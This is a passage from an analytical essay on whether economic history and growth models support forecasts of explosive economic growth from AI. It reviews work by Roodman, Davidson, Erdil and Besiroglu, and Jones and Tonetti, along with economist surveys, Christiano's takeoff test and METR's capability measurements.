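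Expected output is a poor measure of what people should care about, though, because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who is already rich. Steady growth gives 3.2 doublings of output by 2100, and reaching the ceiling gives about 13. If each doubling is equally valuable, a 1% chance of reaching the ceiling adds little, because it raises the expected number of doublings from 3.2 to 3.3. Extreme growth dominates the expected value only if a forecaster values the ten-thousandth unit of output about as highly as the second.

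Catastrophe also counts as only a minor loss in an average of output, because output cannot fall below zero. A collapse can subtract no more than what the economy would otherwise have produced, whereas an explosion can add thousands of times as much. Roodman's conclusion is more balanced than his remark about expected values. He thinks the infinities may mean that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, which would make both explosion and collapse more likely.

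### The burden of proof

Many people say that forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, are so wild that they need extremely strong evidence. Karnofsky took this reaction seriously and used economic history for a more modest purpose, to try to work out what starting probability might justify it. His own estimate in 2021 was that the chance of such AI was more than 10% by 2036 and about two-thirds by 2100.

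One possible reason for skepticism is that few centuries can be the most important in history. If humanity's future is as long as its past, there may be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, and if civilisation lasts for billions of years, there are more than ten million. Karnofsky would start with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 for the present century, because humanity may be near the beginning of its history and could plausibly settle the galaxy within the next 100,000 years. He estimated a 15% to 30% chance that this century is the most important. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to that estimate requires evidence roughly 180 to 430 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That is strong evidence, but the strength required can vary by a factor of 10,000 depending on the reference class.

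One objection to forecasts of 100% annual growth is that the world economy has grown by only a few percent a year for two centuries. Karnofsky found this objection reasonable, especially against forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. He answered that the growth rate rose enormously over the longer record, so the steady period may be a "blip". His answer does not depend on the smooth model, since a history of sudden jumps would also show that long periods of steady growth can end.

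His case is stronger than he made it, because even the past two centuries alone do not justify a very low probability of change. If each year is a trial and growth has gone 200 years without a break, Laplace's rule gives a 27% chance of a break by 2100. If the chance in the first year was only 1/300, as Davidson assumed for AGI, the result is still 13%.

Both figures cover breaks in either direction and of any size, including a fall into stagnation, so the chance of a tenfold rise in growth must be lower, perhaps much lower. The calculation also starts counting in 1826, which leaves out the long periods of slow growth before then. It is enough to reject a demand for near-certainty, but it gives no reason to expect explosive growth.

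A sceptic could reply that the speed of the change matters more than its size. In Hanson's preferred fit, the transition to farming took about 2,400 years and the one to industry about 430. A rise in growth from 3% to 30% within a few decades would have no precedent in calendar time under either model. It looks less strange when time is measured in doublings of output, but that measure also makes another jump by 2100 look fairly likely. The choice between years and doublings therefore affects both the forecast and the burden of proof.

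Others doubt that two transitions are enough to support any pattern. Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, asks how anyone can assume that more will follow, or that a simple mathematical function will describe them. Erdil replies that nobody can assume the present growth rate will last forever either, and that any forecast needs some model. That is a fair answer to someone who treats 3% growth as the default, but two transitions are still a small sample.

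### What depends on the growth model

| Claim | Smooth | Episodic | One-off transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods of steady growth can end | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with fewer examples |
| The historical pattern points to faster growth | Yes | Yes, if jumps recur | No |
| The pattern gives an approximate date | Yes | No, only a probability | No |
| A small chance of explosion dominates expected output | Yes | Yes, if the next jump is large enough | Only if something unprecedented causes an explosion |

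Karnofsky's reply to the demand for extraordinary evidence depends only on the first row, so it holds whichever reading is right. A forecast of explosive growth around 2050 depends on the smooth model and on a reason to expect its feedback loop to restart soon. Kokotajlo made a similar distinction in *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines*. He thought people should not use Roodman's model to predict when transformative AI will arrive, because other models draw on more relevant information. But he thought it was still useful for answering claims that such a change would be unprecedented.

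## What AI changes under each model, and what would be seen first

Economists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because firms can spend part of their income on more of them. Workers were too, until the demographic transition, when higher incomes stopped leading to more children. In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson argues that AI could make labour accumulable again. Firms would spend part of their income on AI workers, whose output would pay for more AI workers and for research to improve them.

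For this to happen, AI has to replace people, not just help them. An extra laptop raises output only until everyone who needs one has one. If the software can do its user's job, firms can keep raising output by adding computers, even when there is nobody left to use them.

### How AI workers change the returns to investment

A short production function shows the effect on growth. Suppose output is

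Y = AK^β

where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of everything that output can buy. At present K consists of machines, buildings and other capital, and β is about 0.4, which is capital's share of income. If AI can do every job, AI workers become part of K, and β rises to 1, or to about 0.9 if land and natural resources remain scarce.

Technology improves through research, which also uses up output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a model of this kind. In its simplest version, technology grows at a rate proportional to

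R / A^d

where R is research spending and d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. American data from the twentieth century suggest that d is about 3.1. Doubling research spending can therefore sustain the same rate of progress at a level of technology 2^(1/3.1), or 1.25, times as high.

The table shows what happens if the economy doubles both K and its research spending while the number of people stays the same.

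| Who does the work | β | Effect of doubling K | Effect of doubling K and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.4 | output × 1.32 | output × 1.65 |
| AI, with scarce land | 0.9 | output × 1.87 | output × 2.33 |
| AI, with no scarce input | 1 | output × 2 | output × 2.5 |

When people do the work, doubling investment less than doubles output. Each round of reinvestment adds proportionately less than the one before, and growth fades unless the workforce grows. Once AI does the work and β passes 0.68, output more than doubles when investment doubles, so growth accelerates.

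This restores the smooth model's feedback loop, but in a weak form. With β at 0.9, the matching scale exponent B is only about 0.2, compared with Roodman's 0.55. An economy growing at 3% a year would take about 150 years for its growth rate to pass 30%. Increasing returns alone might therefore accelerate growth, but too slowly to make it explosive this century.

The argument also assumes that the demographic transition stopped the old acceleration. Perhaps ideas instead became much harder to find in the twentieth century, in which case more workers of any kind might not help. Davidson checked this in several growth models. When labour was accumulable, meaning that more output led to more labour, growth accelerated even with the steep modern estimate of how quickly research yields fall. When labour grew independently of output, growth failed to accelerate across a wide range of estimates.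 This suggests that population was the main cause, but only if the models are roughly right, and Davidson thinks it reasonable to remain unsure.

### Cheap AI workers and a new steady rate

Growth could also speed up simply because AI workers are cheap to make. Erdil and Besiroglu show this with a model that has no technological progress and no increasing returns:

Y = AL^0.7 K^0.3

L is the number of workers, human or AI, K is other capital, and A stays fixed. The economy saves a share s of its output and spends it on AI workers and other capital. Growth exceeds 30% a year if the computing needed to replace one worker costs no more than

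$150,000 × s^(10/7)

An AI worker would cost an estimated $15,000 or so, based on 2023 hardware prices and a figure of 10^15 operations a second for the human brain. At that cost, the economy would have to save about 20% of its output, which is ordinary for a Western country. If each AI worker cost four times as much, the same saving rate would give growth of about 11%.

The calculation generously ignores wear and tear, even though it assumes that chips last three years. On the other hand, it assumes that chips never improve. Its largest assumption is that software exists that can use a brain's worth of computing as well as a brain does.

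Growth in this model settles at a new constant rate, as in one of Hanson's growth modes, rather than continuing to accelerate. Hanson published a similar model in 2001, in which computers take over all human work while their productivity doubles every two years. Davidson reports that growth in that model rises from 4.3% to 45% a year. Output would then double in just under two years, compared with about two weeks in Hanson's extrapolation from past modes.

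The theory of AI and growth is therefore compatible with either reading of history. Growth jumps to a faster steady rate if AI workers mainly add to production, and keeps rising if they also speed up research enough. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed this literature, consider the jump the more reliable result. They find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically on its own, whereas automating research might not.

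### The estimates of 2021 and 2023

Davidson's report assessed two forecasts. In what he called the standard story, income per person in the leading economies keeps growing at about 2% a year. In the explosive growth story, the acceleration of the past 10,000 years continues. Without advanced AI, he expected growth to be slower than in either story, mainly because population growth is slowing.

He thought increasing returns had probably been important in the past, but accepted that major structural changes also took place around the Industrial Revolution. He recommended an "ignorance story" to people who believe growth came in jumps. In this story, another jump is possible, but nobody should trust a predicted date for it.

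He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was more than 10% likely, and in an appendix he put his own estimate at about 30%. He reached the lower bound by giving sufficiently capable AI a more than 30% chance of arriving in time, and explosive growth a more than one-in-three chance of following if it did. He thought it less than 50% likely that a bottleneck, such as regulation or the time physical experiments take, would keep growth below 30%.

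Davidson also corrected Roodman's projection for the slower growth of recent decades. This moved the first year of explosive growth from 2043 to the 2080s, and he gave the later date more weight.

Erdil and Besiroglu were more confident, putting the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Of the nine objections they examined, they took regulation especially seriously, but thought it would have to be global and lasting to hold growth down. They also thought the theory of increasing returns described economic history fairly well, but wrote that they would find the case for explosive growth from AI persuasive even if it didn't.

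### Weak links

The models so far let AI take over nearly everything. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) considers the period when people still do some of the work. In its model, output comes from many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks that improve slowest, called weak links, hold back the whole economy. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

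Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share S of GDP. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − S))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so even infinitely productive programmers would raise output by only about 2% if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti also consider half of all work that people are paid for, which makes up about a third of GDP and roughly corresponds to jobs that people can do remotely on a computer. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, perfect automation of this work would raise output by less than a fifth.

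The result is very sensitive to σ. Output rises by 50% if σ is 0.5 and 3.4-fold if it is 0.75. These are one-off gains, so the growth rate depends on how fast they arrive. A 3.4-fold rise over ten years is growth of about 13% a year, while the same rise within four and a half years would be explosive growth while it lasted.

To calibrate their model, Jones and Tonetti studied the American economy since 1950. They estimate that 87% of productivity growth would not have happened if machines had improved but firms had used them only for the tasks already automated in 1950. The estimate depends on asking ChatGPT when tasks were automated, a step they call heroic.

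Jones and Tonetti then simulated two futures. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people remain essential for some tasks. If they do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

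*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, argues that even the faster scenario is too slow. Its author expects automation to happen sooner than Jones is willing to imagine, and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040 as a result. The post quotes 13% for 2040 in the fastest scenario, while the March version of the paper gives just under 10%. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are preliminary.

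### Models built around AI research

Other recent models focus on how AI itself improves. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two feedback loops. Progress in one field of research helps other fields, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough.

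Davidson and colleagues' results look very different from Jones and Tonetti's, but in both papers the outcome depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti base that speed on decades of past automation, while Davidson and colleagues draw on the much faster recent progress of AI, and neither choice follows from economic theory.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) lets users choose such assumptions for themselves. The model has three linked parts:

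- **AI development.** Investment in chips and research produces effective computing power, meaning computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software.
- **Automation.** More computing power for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more for running the systems provides more digital workers.
- **The economy.** Automated tasks raise output, and some of that output pays for more AI.

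*GATE* also includes the costs of expanding capital quickly and can allow for investors' uncertainty about AI. But it distinguishes tasks only by complexity, without separating physical work from thinking, and it leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI. According to its documentation, growth in models without such progress often levels off after full automation, which would look like a new growth mode.

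| Work | Main evidence | Does the result need smooth growth in the past? |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2021) | Long-run history and modern growth models | Partly; jumps would leave him less sure, but he would not rule out an explosion |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Growth models, research data and hardware prices | No, though it would help |
| *GATE* | Computing costs and assumptions about automation | No |
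| Jones and Tonetti | American data since 1950 | No |
| Davidson and colleagues | Trends in AI progress | No |

The model in Jones and Tonetti's paper reproduces steady growth in the past and still has growth accelerating for at least the next fifty years. A forecaster can therefore distrust every population estimate from before 1700 and still expect AI to speed up growth. But that forecaster loses a precedent for the feedback loop, and so one reason to believe the models.

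### What economists expect

Most economists do not expect explosive growth. In a 2018 survey that Davidson examined, every expert was at least 90% sure that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year, on average, until 2100. However, the experts saw growth figures only for the twentieth century and were not asked to consider advanced AI.

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked four groups for forecasts of US economic growth. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI and AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year. Growth in 2025 was 2.4%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

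On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does the work as cheaply and reliably as they do. Many growth models predict explosive growth under conditions close to these. Yet even in this scenario, the economists' median growth forecast for 2050 was 3.5%. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the AI specialists expected 5.3%.

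Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. The scenarios described only what AI could do, so respondents could assume that regulation or slow adoption would delay its use. Economists also cited ageing populations, possible infrastructure shortages and how earlier general-purpose technologies had affected growth.

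These reasons depend on the choice of history more than the growth models do. Computers spread through rich economies without raising their long-run growth rate, and someone who expects AI to do the same has good grounds for a forecast near 3%. But that record covers only the industrial era and includes no technology that replaced workers in most tasks, so it is weak evidence about the rapid scenario. The weak-links model gives a better reason for a low forecast because it explains what would hold growth back.

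### A resumed trend or a new growth mode

Under the smooth model, AI would let growth resume its long-run acceleration by making up for falling birth rates. The forecast depends almost entirely on AI, because nothing else in the model makes up for them. If AI never replaces most workers, growth should slow.

Under the episodic model, AI is a candidate for the next growth mode. In 2022 Erdil estimated a 65% chance that AI would be the cause if growth jumped again within about a century, because he could see no other fast-growing technology that might plausibly take over the economy. He did not put the chance higher because people in 1400 would not have predicted that industry would be the next mode, as it was not growing unusually fast at the time. Combined with his 20% chance of a jump by 2100, his estimate implies a 13% chance of a jump caused by AI and a 7% chance of one with another cause.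 He also expected the new mode to be steady, lasting some number of doublings before returns diminished.

A year later, he and Besiroglu gave even odds, much higher than the earlier estimate, but only for explosive growth that follows automation. They relied on growth models instead of a count of past growth modes.

How fast AI would have to work also affects whether a speed-up would count as a continuation of the old trend. In the smooth model, 1/g falls by B a year, so any forecast of growth rates at two dates implies a value of B.

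| Forecast | Matching B |
|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, automation as in the past | 0.2 |
| Roodman's estimate for the past 12,000 years | 0.55 |
| Jones and Tonetti, everything improves like computers | 0.6 |
| Bayesian Investor, 30% growth by 2040 | about 2 |
| Davidson and colleagues, singularity within six years | between 5 and 6 |

The last two rows assume that growth starts at about 3%. Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario closely matches the historical trend, probably by coincidence. The two fastest forecasts require growth to accelerate several times more sharply than it has on average in the past. If they came true, economic historians would see a jump, even if a feedback loop between output and ideas had caused it. So regardless of how growth behaved in the Middle Ages, the smooth model is a poor precedent for explosive growth by 2040.

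### Christiano's test

If growth speeds up, the two models imply different amounts of warning. Christiano proposed a test in 2018 to separate what he called slow and fast takeoff. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve very fast growth.

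The smooth model passes the test easily when B is 0.55, because the four-year doubling ends roughly five and a half years before the first one-year doubling starts. Each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before, so the doubling just before a one-year doubling takes about a year and a half. The model fails only if B is above 2, and the forecast of 30% growth by 2040 corresponds to a B of about 2.

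In the episodic model, whether output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one depends on how gradual the transition is. In Hanson's 2004 scenario, output first doubles within a single year in 2045. If growth is 7% in 2041, output grows 1.98-fold over the four years before 2045, mostly in the last of them, and so narrowly misses the four-year doubling. A sharper transition would miss it by much more.

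AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied the test to history by looking for times when output doubled in n years without having already doubled in 4n. It found two apparent cases:

- Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years.
- It doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, probably without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years.

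Both cases fall in the early millennia of farming, and there have been none since, even during the Industrial Revolution. This fits Christiano's view that farming could have been a real break while industry was more gradual. But output figures for the early dates are mostly guesswork, and a different guess for 4000 BC could remove one of the cases or create a new one. The check is therefore better evidence that industrialisation came with some warning than that farming came with none.

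### How early a new growth mode would be visible

Erdil judged from the two past growth transitions that people can see one coming less than half an economic doubling time in advance, which is at most about eleven years at today's growth rate. He concluded that the lack of any sign now shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how likely a transition is in the next hundred years.

Hanson's preferred fit gives a wide range for how long the next transition would take. The change to farming took about 1% of foraging's doubling time, and the change to industry took about 47% of farming's. Applied to a doubling time of 23 years, those fractions give about three months and eleven years. Because there are only two past cases, Erdil's limit could easily be too high or too low.

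In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano described how the early stages might look if an automated part of the economy doubled every one or two years. By the time it makes up 10% of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to total growth, and a year or two later it adds ten. He thought this plausible for AI but didn't expect a fast takeoff by his test, partly because the automated sector would still depend on the rest of the economy.

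The sector would be visible long before it noticeably raised total growth. If the rest of the economy grew at 3%, such a sector would take 7 to 15 years to grow from 0.1% of output to 10%. When it reached 1%, it would add at most one percentage point to growth, which an ordinary boom could also do. It would then take only 4 to 8 more years to reach 10%. Fast-growing sectors would therefore be an earlier sign of the next growth mode than an acceleration in gross world product (GWP).

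A fast-growing sector is a weak signal by itself because, as Hanson pointed out, many such sectors slow down before they affect the whole economy. Davidson cited a forecast that the market for deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would grow by 42% a year from 2017 to 2023, which is within Christiano's range. He took this more seriously than growth in other small markets because AI might eventually do a large share of all mental work.

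Davidson also looked at seven tests that the economist William Nordhaus designed to check American data for signs of an approaching growth explosion. They covered measures such as productivity, wages and the share of income that goes to capital. Five of the tests suggested that the economy was not heading for an explosion, and the other two suggested one might come around 2100. These results lowered Davidson's probability for explosive growth by 2040 but hardly affected it for the second half of the century. The data ended in 2014, before most of the recent progress in AI.

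Capital's share of income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, in the figures Jones and Tonetti use. In the simple production function above, growth begins to accelerate by itself once β passes 0.68, so a continued rise would be a warning sign. But a stable share would not rule out a later speed-up, because in Jones and Tonetti's main scenario growth accelerates while capital's share stays close to 37%.

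They ran their slower simulation with some tasks that machines could never do, with all tasks automated eventually, and with a case in between. Growth ends up low in the first case, explodes in the second and keeps rising for a long time in the third. The three paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so growth statistics from that period would not show which path the simulated economy was on.

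### The evidence in late 2026

World growth shows no sign of a break so far. The IMF's forecast of 3.1% for 2026 is slightly below the average for the 2010s and far below the 19% that a four-year doubling requires. This counts against a smooth acceleration that is already well advanced. It is only weak evidence against one that has just resumed, because the change would be too slight to notice at first, and even weaker evidence against a sudden jump.

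Businesses are still adopting AI gradually. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures that a quarter of American businesses use it, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. A firm counts as a user whether it uses AI for a few emails or for most of its work, so the figures don't measure how much labour AI has replaced.

The capabilities of AI systems are improving much faster. The research organisation METR measures them by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. That is an average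 doubling time of 4.2 months, so progress seems to have sped up during the period, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the increase probably comes from AI helping with the research. This resembles the mechanism of the smooth model, in which progress brings faster progress. But METR compares averages for two periods, and a single step between them would give the same result as a steady acceleration, so the estimate doesn't settle whether AI progress itself is smooth or episodic.

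Neither measurement is yet evidence about GWP. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, while world output grows by 3%, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and its 27-hour figure is for tasks whose answers researchers can check, which excludes much of what people do at work. A system that fails half the time also needs someone to find its mistakes. If Jones and Tonetti are right about weak links, even perfect programming would add only a few percent to output, because other work would hold the economy back. The time horizon could keep doubling for years before it noticeably affected growth statistics, depending mainly on how quickly AI takes over the tasks that METR doesn't measure.
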